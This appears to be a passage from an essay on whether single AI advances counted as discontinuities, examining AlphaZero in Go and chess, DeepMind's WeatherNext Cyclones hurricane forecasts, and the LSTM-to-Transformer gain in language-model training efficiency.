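Christiano replied that by a stone he had only meant a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points, and that the one-stone-a-year trend came from a graph drawn before AlphaGo existed. But he redid the calculation in Elo, and the result was much larger:

- AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo above the best program of 2012. At an earlier rate of 200 a year, that is 16 years of progress.
- Five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead of schedule.
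- At least two of those years came from more hardware during play, which leaves 9 at most.
- Ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top, so he put the lead at 7 to 9 years.

He then added that his overall best guess was about 10 years, which he agreed was a lot more than 5. He didn't show how he got from 7–9 to 10.

Yudkowsky's objection therefore had some merit, because changing the unit roughly doubled the answer. The answer also depends on the earlier rate of progress. If programs gained one stone a year and a stone is 230 Elo, they gained 230 Elo a year, and 3,200 points put AlphaZero 9 years ahead before any allowance for hardware. Doubts about the 2012 programs are harder to account for. If those programs were weaker than people thought, AlphaGo and its successors gained more and the earlier trend was slower, both of which make the jump larger.

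Like Google Translate's switch to neural networks, Go is close enough to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold that it could fall on either side. It is a poor example of a single change, though. If the first AlphaGo was in line with the earlier trend, the lead built up over the next two years and several versions, as DeepMind changed the networks, the training method and the amount of compute.

More hardware during play can't be the main explanation. KataGo, a later open-source program, reportedly plays at about 5 dan on an online server when it runs on a single processor core and does almost no search. Older programs couldn't reach that level even on large clusters. Training such a network takes a great deal of compute, but most of it is used before the game starts.

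### Did chess jump less because more people worked on it?

Christiano argues that the two games differed because hardly anyone had invested in making Go programs stronger, whereas people had worked on chess for decades. A well-funded team in a neglected field can quickly make improvements that nobody else has tried, but in a crowded field others have already made most of them, and a new method has to beat strong existing systems. He points out that the first AlphaGo involved much more engineering than any earlier Go program.

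AlphaZero is a useful test of this idea because DeepMind used essentially the same method in both games. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. The other 839 were draws, so AlphaZero led by 52 Elo, or at most about a year of Stockfish's progress. Its opponent, Stockfish 8, was already a year old when DeepMind announced its first results in December 2017, so by AI Impacts' method there was practically no jump. By January 2020, Stockfish had gained 150 Elo over version 8 through its usual small patches, still with a handwritten evaluation.

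The same method put DeepMind about ten years ahead in Go and hardly ahead in chess. Christiano's explanation predicts this, but the two games differ in other ways that could produce the same result. Counting the pieces already gives a decent evaluation of many chess positions, while nobody had found a comparably simple rule for Go. A method that learns to evaluate positions would then gain more in Go, regardless of how many people had worked on each game. Airbnb's engineers similarly concluded from their work on search ranking that a new architecture helped only when it fixed a particular weakness of the old system.

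Draws could also shrink the gap in chess, because an engine that draws 84% of its games can't build a large Elo lead even if it never loses. Draws are rare in Go. AlphaZero also used specialized chips, unlike Stockfish, and people still argue about whether Stockfish would have done better with more computing power. In Go, DeepMind introduced a new method and a much larger budget at the same time, so that case alone can't show how much each contributed.

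Chess and Go show that the gain from a new method in one field is a poor guide to its gain in another, but two games are too few to measure how much of the difference comes from investment. That would require several games with similar rules and draw rates but very different amounts of earlier work, and preferably a new engine that cost about the same in each.

NNUE counts against the strongest version of the investment argument, that a heavily worked field has no large single improvements left. Nasu published the idea in April 2018, in a document for a shogi tournament. Over roughly the next two years, Stockfish's many developers and testers gained between 80 and 95 Elo from version 9 to version 11, still using the handwritten evaluation. The network then added about as much in one patch, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) notes that it did so on a standard computer, without the expensive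 graphics card that Leela needed.

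## Hurricane forecasting: a learned model and a decade of progress

Like Stockfish's developers, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) measures its performance carefully. It publishes the average errors in its forecasts every year, so new methods can be compared with a long record. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's August announcement of its AI cyclone model, says that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which it equates to roughly a decade of meteorological progress. By the time of the announcement, NHC forecasters had used the model for most of a season.

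### Why one storm needed two models

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and solve the equations that govern how air moves. They start from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather everywhere that combines new observations with an earlier forecast. They then calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change over a short interval, and repeat this until they reach the day being forecast.

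No analysis is exact, and small errors grow with time. Forecasters therefore run a model many times with slight variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If the forecasts stay close together, the outcome is fairly predictable. Their average also tends to be more accurate than a single run, because the errors partly cancel.

A storm's track is the path of its centre, and its intensity is its maximum sustained wind speed. Air currents that can span an ocean steer the storm, so forecasting its track requires a global model. Intensity depends on much smaller processes around the core, which only a fine grid can represent. A fine grid takes so much computation that it limits the area a model can cover and how many times it can be run.

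Forecasters therefore relied on different models for track and intensity. ENS, the global ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has cells about 9 km across. HAFS, the main US hurricane model, has 2 km cells in an inner grid that moves with the storm, but it covers only a region and makes a single forecast. It is also less accurate on track than the best global models, partly because its developers tuned some of its physics for intensity. The resolutions given here are from the referee reports and replies published with *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the *Nature* paper on the new model.

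Track and intensity forecasts have also improved at different rates. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-run gain of about one day of lead time per decade in track forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in NHC's Atlantic track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. But official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane intensity didn't improve substantially between 1970 and 2010. They then began to improve after a US programme invested heavily in HWRF, a regional hurricane model that preceded HAFS.

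### How WeatherNext Cyclones makes a forecast

Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has no equations of motion built in. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models search historical records for patterns too subtle for a person to extract. DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of past global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms.

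The network takes in the latest state of the atmosphere and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Each state describes wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere, on a grid with cells about 28 km across. A whole forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's TPU chips.

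Storm records come as a table of positions, wind speeds and sizes, but the network works with maps, so Alet and colleagues converted the table into maps. One map gives the probability that a storm's centre is at each place. The others give the properties, such as maximum wind, that a storm centred there would have. During training, the property maps are blank except close to a real storm, so the network's values elsewhere don't count as errors. A separate program follows the peaks on the probability map from step to step and reads each storm's properties from the other maps.

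Training on weather and storm data together should help because 5,000 storms are few for a network this large. The network can learn how the atmosphere behaves from the weather data, then use that knowledge to estimate a storm's strength.

The team developed what it calls functional generative networks to produce an ensemble of forecast scenarios. For each scenario, the program feeds 32 random numbers into the network's layers, which slightly changes the network's calculations. The same numbers affect the whole map, so neighbouring places vary together in a plausible way. The team also trained four separate copies of the network and draws scenarios from all of them. GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous ensemble model, refined random noise about 40 times for each forecast step. The new network needs one pass and is about eight times as fast, although it is larger.

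Training has to reward the right amount of variety as well as accuracy. For each example, the network makes two forecasts, and the team scores each predicted quantity as follows, with lower scores better:

score = average error of the two forecasts − half the difference between them

Suppose a storm's winds reach 100 knots (about 115 miles an hour). Two forecasts of 90 knots score 10, while a pair of 90 and 110 scores 0. Over many examples, the average score is lowest when the forecasts vary about as much as the real outcomes do.

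Each forecast starts from an ECMWF analysis that takes hours to arrive, so there are delays even though the network is fast. Forecasters use a run that started six hours earlier and shift it to match the storm's latest observed position, as they do with physics-based models. The larger benefit of the network's speed is that it let Google DeepMind increase the ensemble from 50 scenarios in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, which makes rare outcomes easier to detect.

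### How the decade was calculated

Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms around the world from 2023 and 2024. To imitate real use, they trained it only on data from before each test year. They compared it mainly with ENS, HAFS and GenCast, though HAFS covers only the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The model's average lead was more than a day for track, intensity and wind radii (how far strong winds extend from the centre).

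To express the new model's lead in years of progress, the team measured how much two physics-based models had improved over a decade. For track, they compared the average ENS errors of 2005–2014 with those of 2015–2024. For intensity, they compared HWRF's errors in 2009–2014 with those in 2019–2024. They then measured the new model's lead over each older model on the same storms. The last column shows that lead divided by the older model's yearly gain.

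| Measure | Older model's gain in ten years | New model's lead, 2023–2024 | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track: lead time at an average error of 300 km | 22 hours | 27 hours | 12 |
| Track: reduction in error | 65 km | 100 km | 15 |
| Intensity: lead time at an average error of 15 knots | 31 hours | 40 hours | 13 |

All three results exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, with no elapsed time to subtract. Alet and colleagues did not make this calculation for wind radii, so the claim of a decade of progress there is based only on the similar gain in lead time.

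The track result is more reliable than the intensity result. It compares one ensemble average with another, and the test favoured ENS because Alet and colleagues treated its forecasts as available after 6 hours, although forecasters typically get them after 12. For intensity, they compared an ensemble average with single runs of HWRF. They acknowledge that averaging gives ensembles a systematic advantage, so part of the 40-hour lead comes from averaging many forecasts rather than from better individual forecasts. This is still a real advantage of a fast model, because physics-based models with grids as fine as HWRF's require too much computation to run many times.

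The intensity result also depends on the choice of decade. HWRF improved quickly because of the new investment. If the baseline included the forty years before 2010, when intensity forecasts barely improved, the past rate would be much slower, and the same lead could easily equal several decades of progress.

Some of the new model's skill also comes from years of work on physics-based forecasting, the method it may replace. ECMWF produces its analyses with a physics-based model, and WeatherNext Cyclones learned from these analyses and starts its forecasts from them. Stockfish's first networks similarly learned from the old engine's evaluations.

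### The 2025 season

Google DeepMind began publishing live forecasts on June 12, 2025. In a Q&A published by the National Weather Service, NHC's Wallace Hogsett says forecasters first tested the new AI tools, then began using them as guidance as they gained experience during the season. The 2025 season was the first in which NHC used AI-based models in real-time operations.

The table shows average errors from NHC's 2025 verification. The AI figures are for a post-processed version of the model, which Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* identifies by its NHC code, GDMI. Each pair lists the AI model's error first and the official NHC forecast's error second. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and intensity errors are in knots.

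| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 / 31.1 | 27.5 / 27.3 | 9.4 / 9.3 | 8.6 / 7.9 |
| 2 | 41.4 / 49.2 | 38.7 / 41.1 | 12.3 / 13.1 | 11.5 / 10.3 |
| 3 | 66.5 / 81.4 | 45.3 / 52.6 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 12.9 / 10.5 |
| 4 | 111.7 / 113.9 | 56.7 / 77.8 | 17.3 / 17.2 | 15.9 / 14.5 |
| 5 | 173.1 / 168.5 | 87.3 / 111.9 | 21.9 / 20.4 | 16.7 / 14.2 |

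The AI model kept its extra day of lead time over physics-based models when forecasting storm tracks. In the Atlantic, its average error three days ahead was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the two-day errors of ECMWF's main physics-based model (65.2) and the average of the US global ensemble (68.4). In the eastern Pacific, the AI model's three-day forecasts were better than ECMWF's forecasts for a day and a half ahead.

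The AI model's lead over the official forecasts was much smaller. In the Atlantic, the official error reached 66.5 nautical miles at about 63 hours, so the AI model was ahead by 9 hours. In the eastern Pacific, it was ahead by about 15 hours. At the long-run rate of one day per decade, these leads equal about four and six years of progress. NHC's forecasters combine many models with their own judgment, and they had access to the AI model's forecasts, so the official forecasts probably gained some of its accuracy.

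Results for intensity were mixed. In NHC's tables, the AI model beat the official Atlantic intensity forecasts at only three of the eight lead times, between 36 and 60 hours, and tied at 72, although Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that it beat them at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecasts were better at all eight. The AI model kept its advantage of more than a day over HAFS in the Atlantic, where its three-day forecasts had smaller errors than the two-day forecasts of HAFS-A, the version used in the *Nature* paper. In the eastern Pacific, HAFS-A was better at five days, with an error of 12.0 knots compared with 16.7 for the AI model.

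These results cover one season, with only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison and 49 in the eastern Pacific. They exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms because NHC didn't yet have the model's forecasts.

People who relied on the official Atlantic forecasts would hardly have noticed a jump in accuracy in 2025. NHC had set records for Atlantic track accuracy at every lead time in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*), but it set none in 2025. To adjust for how hard the storms were to forecast, NHC calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple method that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. Three days ahead, the official Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 71.0% in 2025, compared with an average of 69.6% in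 2020–2024. In the eastern Pacific, skill rose from 68.5% to 75.6%, and average track errors were the lowest on record from one to five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues don't estimate how much of that improvement came from AI.

### Hurricane Melissa and the 2026 season

Forecasters valued the model most for predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 35 miles an hour within a day. They told CNN's Freedman that accurate forecasts of such changes were a "holy grail", in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*. The best-known example is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, at Category 5, the highest category.

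Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that, five days in advance, the model gave an 80% chance that Hurricane Melissa would make landfall in Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. Forecasts from traditional models still varied between that outcome and a weaker storm in Haiti. According to slides from NOAA, NHC's parent agency, NHC officially forecast rapid strengthening to Category 4 five days ahead. A day later, it predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles. According to the slides, the AI model's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

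The forecast for Melissa was an impressive success, but a single storm can't show whether 80% was the right probability. The model's intensity forecasts also look better judged by Melissa than by the season's averages.

Results for 2026 were better for track. Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6, the AI model's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% lower than NHC's, with the largest lead at five days. NHC's five-day errors in the Atlantic have fallen by 60–70% over the past 20 years, and at that rate a 30% reduction equals about six to eight years of progress. For intensity, the model was about as accurate as NHC's forecasts. HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases, was more accurate than both.

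The average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. People deciding whether to evacuate an area need forecasts that don't swing back and forth every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, the AI model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts shifted far more between updates than the official ones. Franklin's analysis suggests that NHC settled on the right track sooner. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for this consistency, which may explain part of the AI model's lead over the official forecasts.

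### How much of the gain came earlier

Several learned weather models came before WeatherNext Cyclones. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast both appeared in 2022 and produced single forecasts. GenCast, which produced ensembles of forecasts, followed in 2023. ECMWF also developed a learned model, AIFS, which is now in operation. WeatherNext Cyclones has an architecture very similar to GenCast's, but with 24 Transformer layers instead of 16, and the layers are wider.

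In published tests on general weather in 2023, the new model's forecasts scored 10.8% better than those of ENS and 6.5% better than those of GenCast, for the same quantities. GenCast was therefore roughly 4% to 5% better than ENS, which is about two fifths of the total improvement. This estimate is for quantities such as temperature and wind around the world, so it may not apply to storm tracks.

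Alet and colleagues compared the new model's track forecasts with those of a version trained only on weather data, using the same conventional tracking program for both. Adding the storm records reduced track errors only marginally, and only for forecasts more than five days ahead. Most of the track gain must therefore have come from better forecasts of the global weather, which had been improving with each new learned model. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* also found that a model trained like AIFS was substantially better at forecasting tracks, although it greatly underestimated intensity.

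The intensity gain was more sudden. Alet and colleagues ran the conventional tracker and the new one on the same network's forecasts. The new tracker, which takes intensity from storm maps that earlier learned models lacked, was consistently better. NHC's new guidance therefore brought forecasters a gradual improvement in track and a more abrupt one in intensity in the same season.

Even that season included more than one change. On September 25, 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the tracker but kept the same network. The first tracker had blurred the values around the storm's centre, so replacing it noticeably improved the intensity forecasts and greatly improved the wind radius forecasts.

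One referee for *Nature* called the paper's claim of a "paradigm shift" overstated. The model's storm predictions don't influence its later weather predictions, so the referee saw it as a global weather model with an added component that estimates storm properties. The team agreed that this was true during a forecast but argued that joint training still mattered. The storm records had little effect on track forecasts, which suggests that the referee was largely right about how the system works. Still, the added component made a global AI model useful for forecasting intensity.

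### Accurate intensity from a coarse grid

Nobody can yet fully explain why the model's intensity forecasts are so good, and Google DeepMind calls this an open research question. One cell of the model's 28 km grid covers the area of nearly 200 cells in HAFS's inner grid, even though forecasters had considered high resolution the main requirement for accurate intensity forecasts. A smaller version of the model, with cells about 111 km across, also mostly beats the earlier models.

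Alet and colleagues offer a partial explanation in their reply to the referees. A conventional tracker takes a storm's intensity from the strongest surface wind on the grid, but that value is too low because each cell averages over a large area. The new network instead estimates intensity from all the atmospheric quantities it predicts. It can do this without simulating the storm's core if the surrounding weather contains enough information about the core's strength.

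Other learned models provide some evidence for this. When Alet and colleagues estimated GenCast's wind speeds from its central pressures, its intensity errors fell significantly, though the new model remained more accurate. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar correction for AIFS. According to Local 10, it reduced the model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. These forecasts must already have contained much of the information about intensity, even though their gridded winds were too weak.

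How a model is trained also matters. In ECMWF's experiments, a model that was not trained on long sequences of its own predictions kept most of the improvement in track forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours. At least some of the earlier models' weakness therefore came from their training rather than their coarse grids. These results don't show which features of the surrounding weather the new network relies on, or whether those features would still be reliable for types of storm that are rare among the 5,000 in its training data.

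## From LSTM to Transformer: a gain that grows with compute

BERT, WeatherNext Cyclones and the Google Translate of 2020 all contain Transformers. Their developers compared each new system with the one before it, at the size they meant to deploy. For language models, researchers have also compared the Transformer with the LSTM at many sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the compute used for training. The improvement can therefore be modest in a small experiment and enormous in a large training run.

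### Compute-equivalent gain

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1% would have a loss of 4.6. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The part a better model could still remove is called the reducible loss. In experiments it falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of what remains.

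The compute-equivalent gain, f(C), compares two training methods using these curves. The new method with compute C ÷ f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the compute.

Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. The two methods perform equally well when

a × C^(−α) = b × (C ÷ f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

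f(C) = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows. The exponent 1 − α/β is positive in this case, so the gain rises with C.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers and fitted such curves to the results. In the latest version of the paper, a is 39.7 and α is 0.067 for the LSTM, while b is 86.2 and β is 0.093 for the Transformer. The exponent in the formula is therefore about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. The table is calculated from these rounded values. Only its first row is within the range of the experiments.

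| Operations used to train the LSTM | Operations a Transformer needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 93 |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

The gain is larger if the Transformer gets the 10^20 operations instead. By the same curves, an LSTM would need about 5 × 10^22 operations to match it, a gain of more than 500 rather than 93. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues give for particular years appear to be calculated this way, since they start from the compute developers were using to train their newest models.

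### What the experiments compared

The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same web pages, split into tokens the same way. For each architecture, the researchers tuned the learning rate at a range of model sizes. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

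The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach the lower, better loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

In separate experiments, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer and changed one component at a time. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal values. A better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, gave a gain of 1.67 times. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44 times, and a newer type of unit gave 1.17 times. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

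These gains can't be multiplied to find their combined effect. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes since 2017 predicts that training should have become 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the same method predicts a gain of 21.7 at the higher loss threshold, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so putting one old part back does more harm than it did in the network it came from. The same problem may affect the separately measured gains for AlexNet and GNMT, where each test also removed or added one feature of a finished system.

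The four changes also hardly affected how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. A Transformer without them had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Changing the optimizer made little difference to the exponent either. In the team's training experiments, only the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer clearly gave a gain that grew with scale.

### Accounting for a 3,360-fold gain

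Another change, unrelated to architecture, also brought a gain that grew with scale. It concerned how developers divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Their rule would use ten times as much compute to train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at similar rates, and used this finding to train a model called Chinchilla. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for this second rule, the same tenfold increase would go to a model 2.8 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much data.

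The earlier rule came from small models, where it worked well. The two rules are roughly equivalent at about 10^20 operations, but the gap between them widens as compute grows. Nobody knows how many developers followed the earlier rule, so the gain from dropping it is hypothetical for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results with an estimate from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, for a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the last column are based on logarithms.

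| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows together make up 88% of the total. At the small scale of the experiments, however, the total gain is only about 76, even with generous estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens.

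Gundlach and colleagues had set out to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. Ho and colleagues attributed a factor of 60 to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or many small improvements that they didn't test. The estimate of 22,000 may also be too high. Whitfill (2025) argues that it is biased because the best methods tend to appear in the models with the most compute, and that correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten.

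### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a developer switches to Transformers in 2017, never changes the method again, and increases its compute about fourfold every year. Each new model will be further ahead of an LSTM trained with the same compute than the last one was. Anyone who measures progress against the LSTM will record algorithmic progress every year, although the algorithm has stayed the same.

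Compute has grown fairly steadily. Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Gundlach and colleagues assume 4.1-fold. At that pace, the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold gain, so the rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes how much better the methods became after the switch to Transformers.

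This makes the jump hard to convert into years of progress. At Ho and colleagues' doubling time of eight months, the 7.9-fold gain in the small experiments equals two years of progress, the 77-fold gain at 2017 compute just over four, and the 352-fold gain at 2023 compute between five and six. But their trend includes the Transformer's own gain, which raises the rate and so makes the jump equal fewer years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything apart from the Transformer adds up to a factor of 9.5 in eleven years, or 23% a year. At that rate, the 77-fold gain equals 21 years. This rate isn't a proper baseline either, because most of those other changes came after 2017. The estimates for the 77-fold gain therefore range from 4 to 21 years, which is too wide to tell whether the Transformer passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

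The size of the jump also depends on when a developer makes the switch. One who switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2023 would have gained a factor of several hundred at once. One who tried a small Transformer in 2017 might have seen a factor of less than eight and reasonably wondered whether it was worth rebuilding everything. Meta's engineers similarly found that recommendation models with hand-made features could still beat the new sequence model when compute was scarce.

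*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that growing compute also makes such inventions harder to miss. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the best LSTM so clearly that researchers would have noticed. But a 10% gain in a small experiment can go unnoticed if the competing method is better tuned. If this is right, larger compute budgets can lead to new discoveries as well as increase the gains from old ones.

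### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained only very small models. At a reducible loss of 3.4, which is a total loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%. The largest Transformer took around 2 × 10^17 operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations is about 65,000 times larger. Even the 29-fold gain probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curve for the LSTM reaches a reducible loss of 3.4 at about 8 × 10^17 operations, several times the training compute estimated by the same rule for the largest LSTM.

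Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents has a large effect. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't keep that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more meaningful, since the second calculation also changes losses that the team had measured. The first range still includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The total also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930, about twice the latest figure. In all these variations, though, most of the gain came from the Transformer and the better balance of data and size.

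The choice of LSTM is another weak point. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain network with a single layer, which did better at every size than one with two, and left out dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, because it made the LSTM worse. This was a fair choice for small language models, but the LSTMs that Google used for translation in 2016 were very different, with eight layers in each half, residual connections and attention. The Transformer's lead might be smaller against that kind of network, or against a better-tuned LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has tried to do the same for LSTMs.

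Evidence from other work is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models, Droppo and Elibol (2021), that also found loss falls faster with compute in Transformers than in LSTMs. Several other studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer hardly affects the exponent. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Transformer's lead grew over the range they covered, but much weaker evidence that it reached 352 rather than, say, 100 or 1,000.

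### Progress with compute held fixed

The training data is the largest omission. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) combined the published training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Every recipe was for a Transformer. They compared the models on ten benchmarks because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different texts. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times, or a doubling every 13 months.

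Better data could therefore account for far more than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed at small scale and left out of their main total. Including a 12-fold gain from data would lower the Transformer's share from 72% to 55%, though this is a rough estimate because it combines benchmark scores with loss. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They think efficiency may be the wrong measure of the work on recipes, since much of that work made it possible to use so much compute by keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

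*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares the cost of training a language model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2019 and now. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training a model that does as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests now costs $73 with a program called nanochat, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 to better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, and the essay's author claims no expertise in training language models. Without the hardware factor, they imply a 100-fold gain in seven years, again a doubling about every 13 months.

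Forethought got the same doubling time with a different method. It used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to calculate the gain from 2017 to 2025. The gain was 21,400-fold with growing compute, a doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 operations, a doubling about every 13 months. The three estimates agree partly by luck, because Forethought's comes almost entirely from the Transformer, whereas the other two start after the field had adopted it and get their largest single contribution from data.

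Forethought also thinks mixture-of-experts models may be a second case like the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a constant gain of 2, but one study Forethought cites puts the gain at 7 with 10^22 operations, and another puts it at 20 with 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. The two estimates differ too much for either to be reliable, but if the gain does grow with compute, even less of the past progress would have happened at a fixed scale.

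### Anthropic's figures for 2026

The Chinchilla result replaced Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing compute. Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

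Kaplan also published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. The table gives some of them, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
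| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss fell by 0.034 in the nearly two years from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the five months from Fable 5 to the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a similar change at OpenAI, where losses have fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than they did from 2022 until then. Loss curves alone can't show whether better algorithms, better data or more compute caused this. They also don't reflect improvements from later stages of training. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both had the same pretraining loss. A later section covers gains of this kind.

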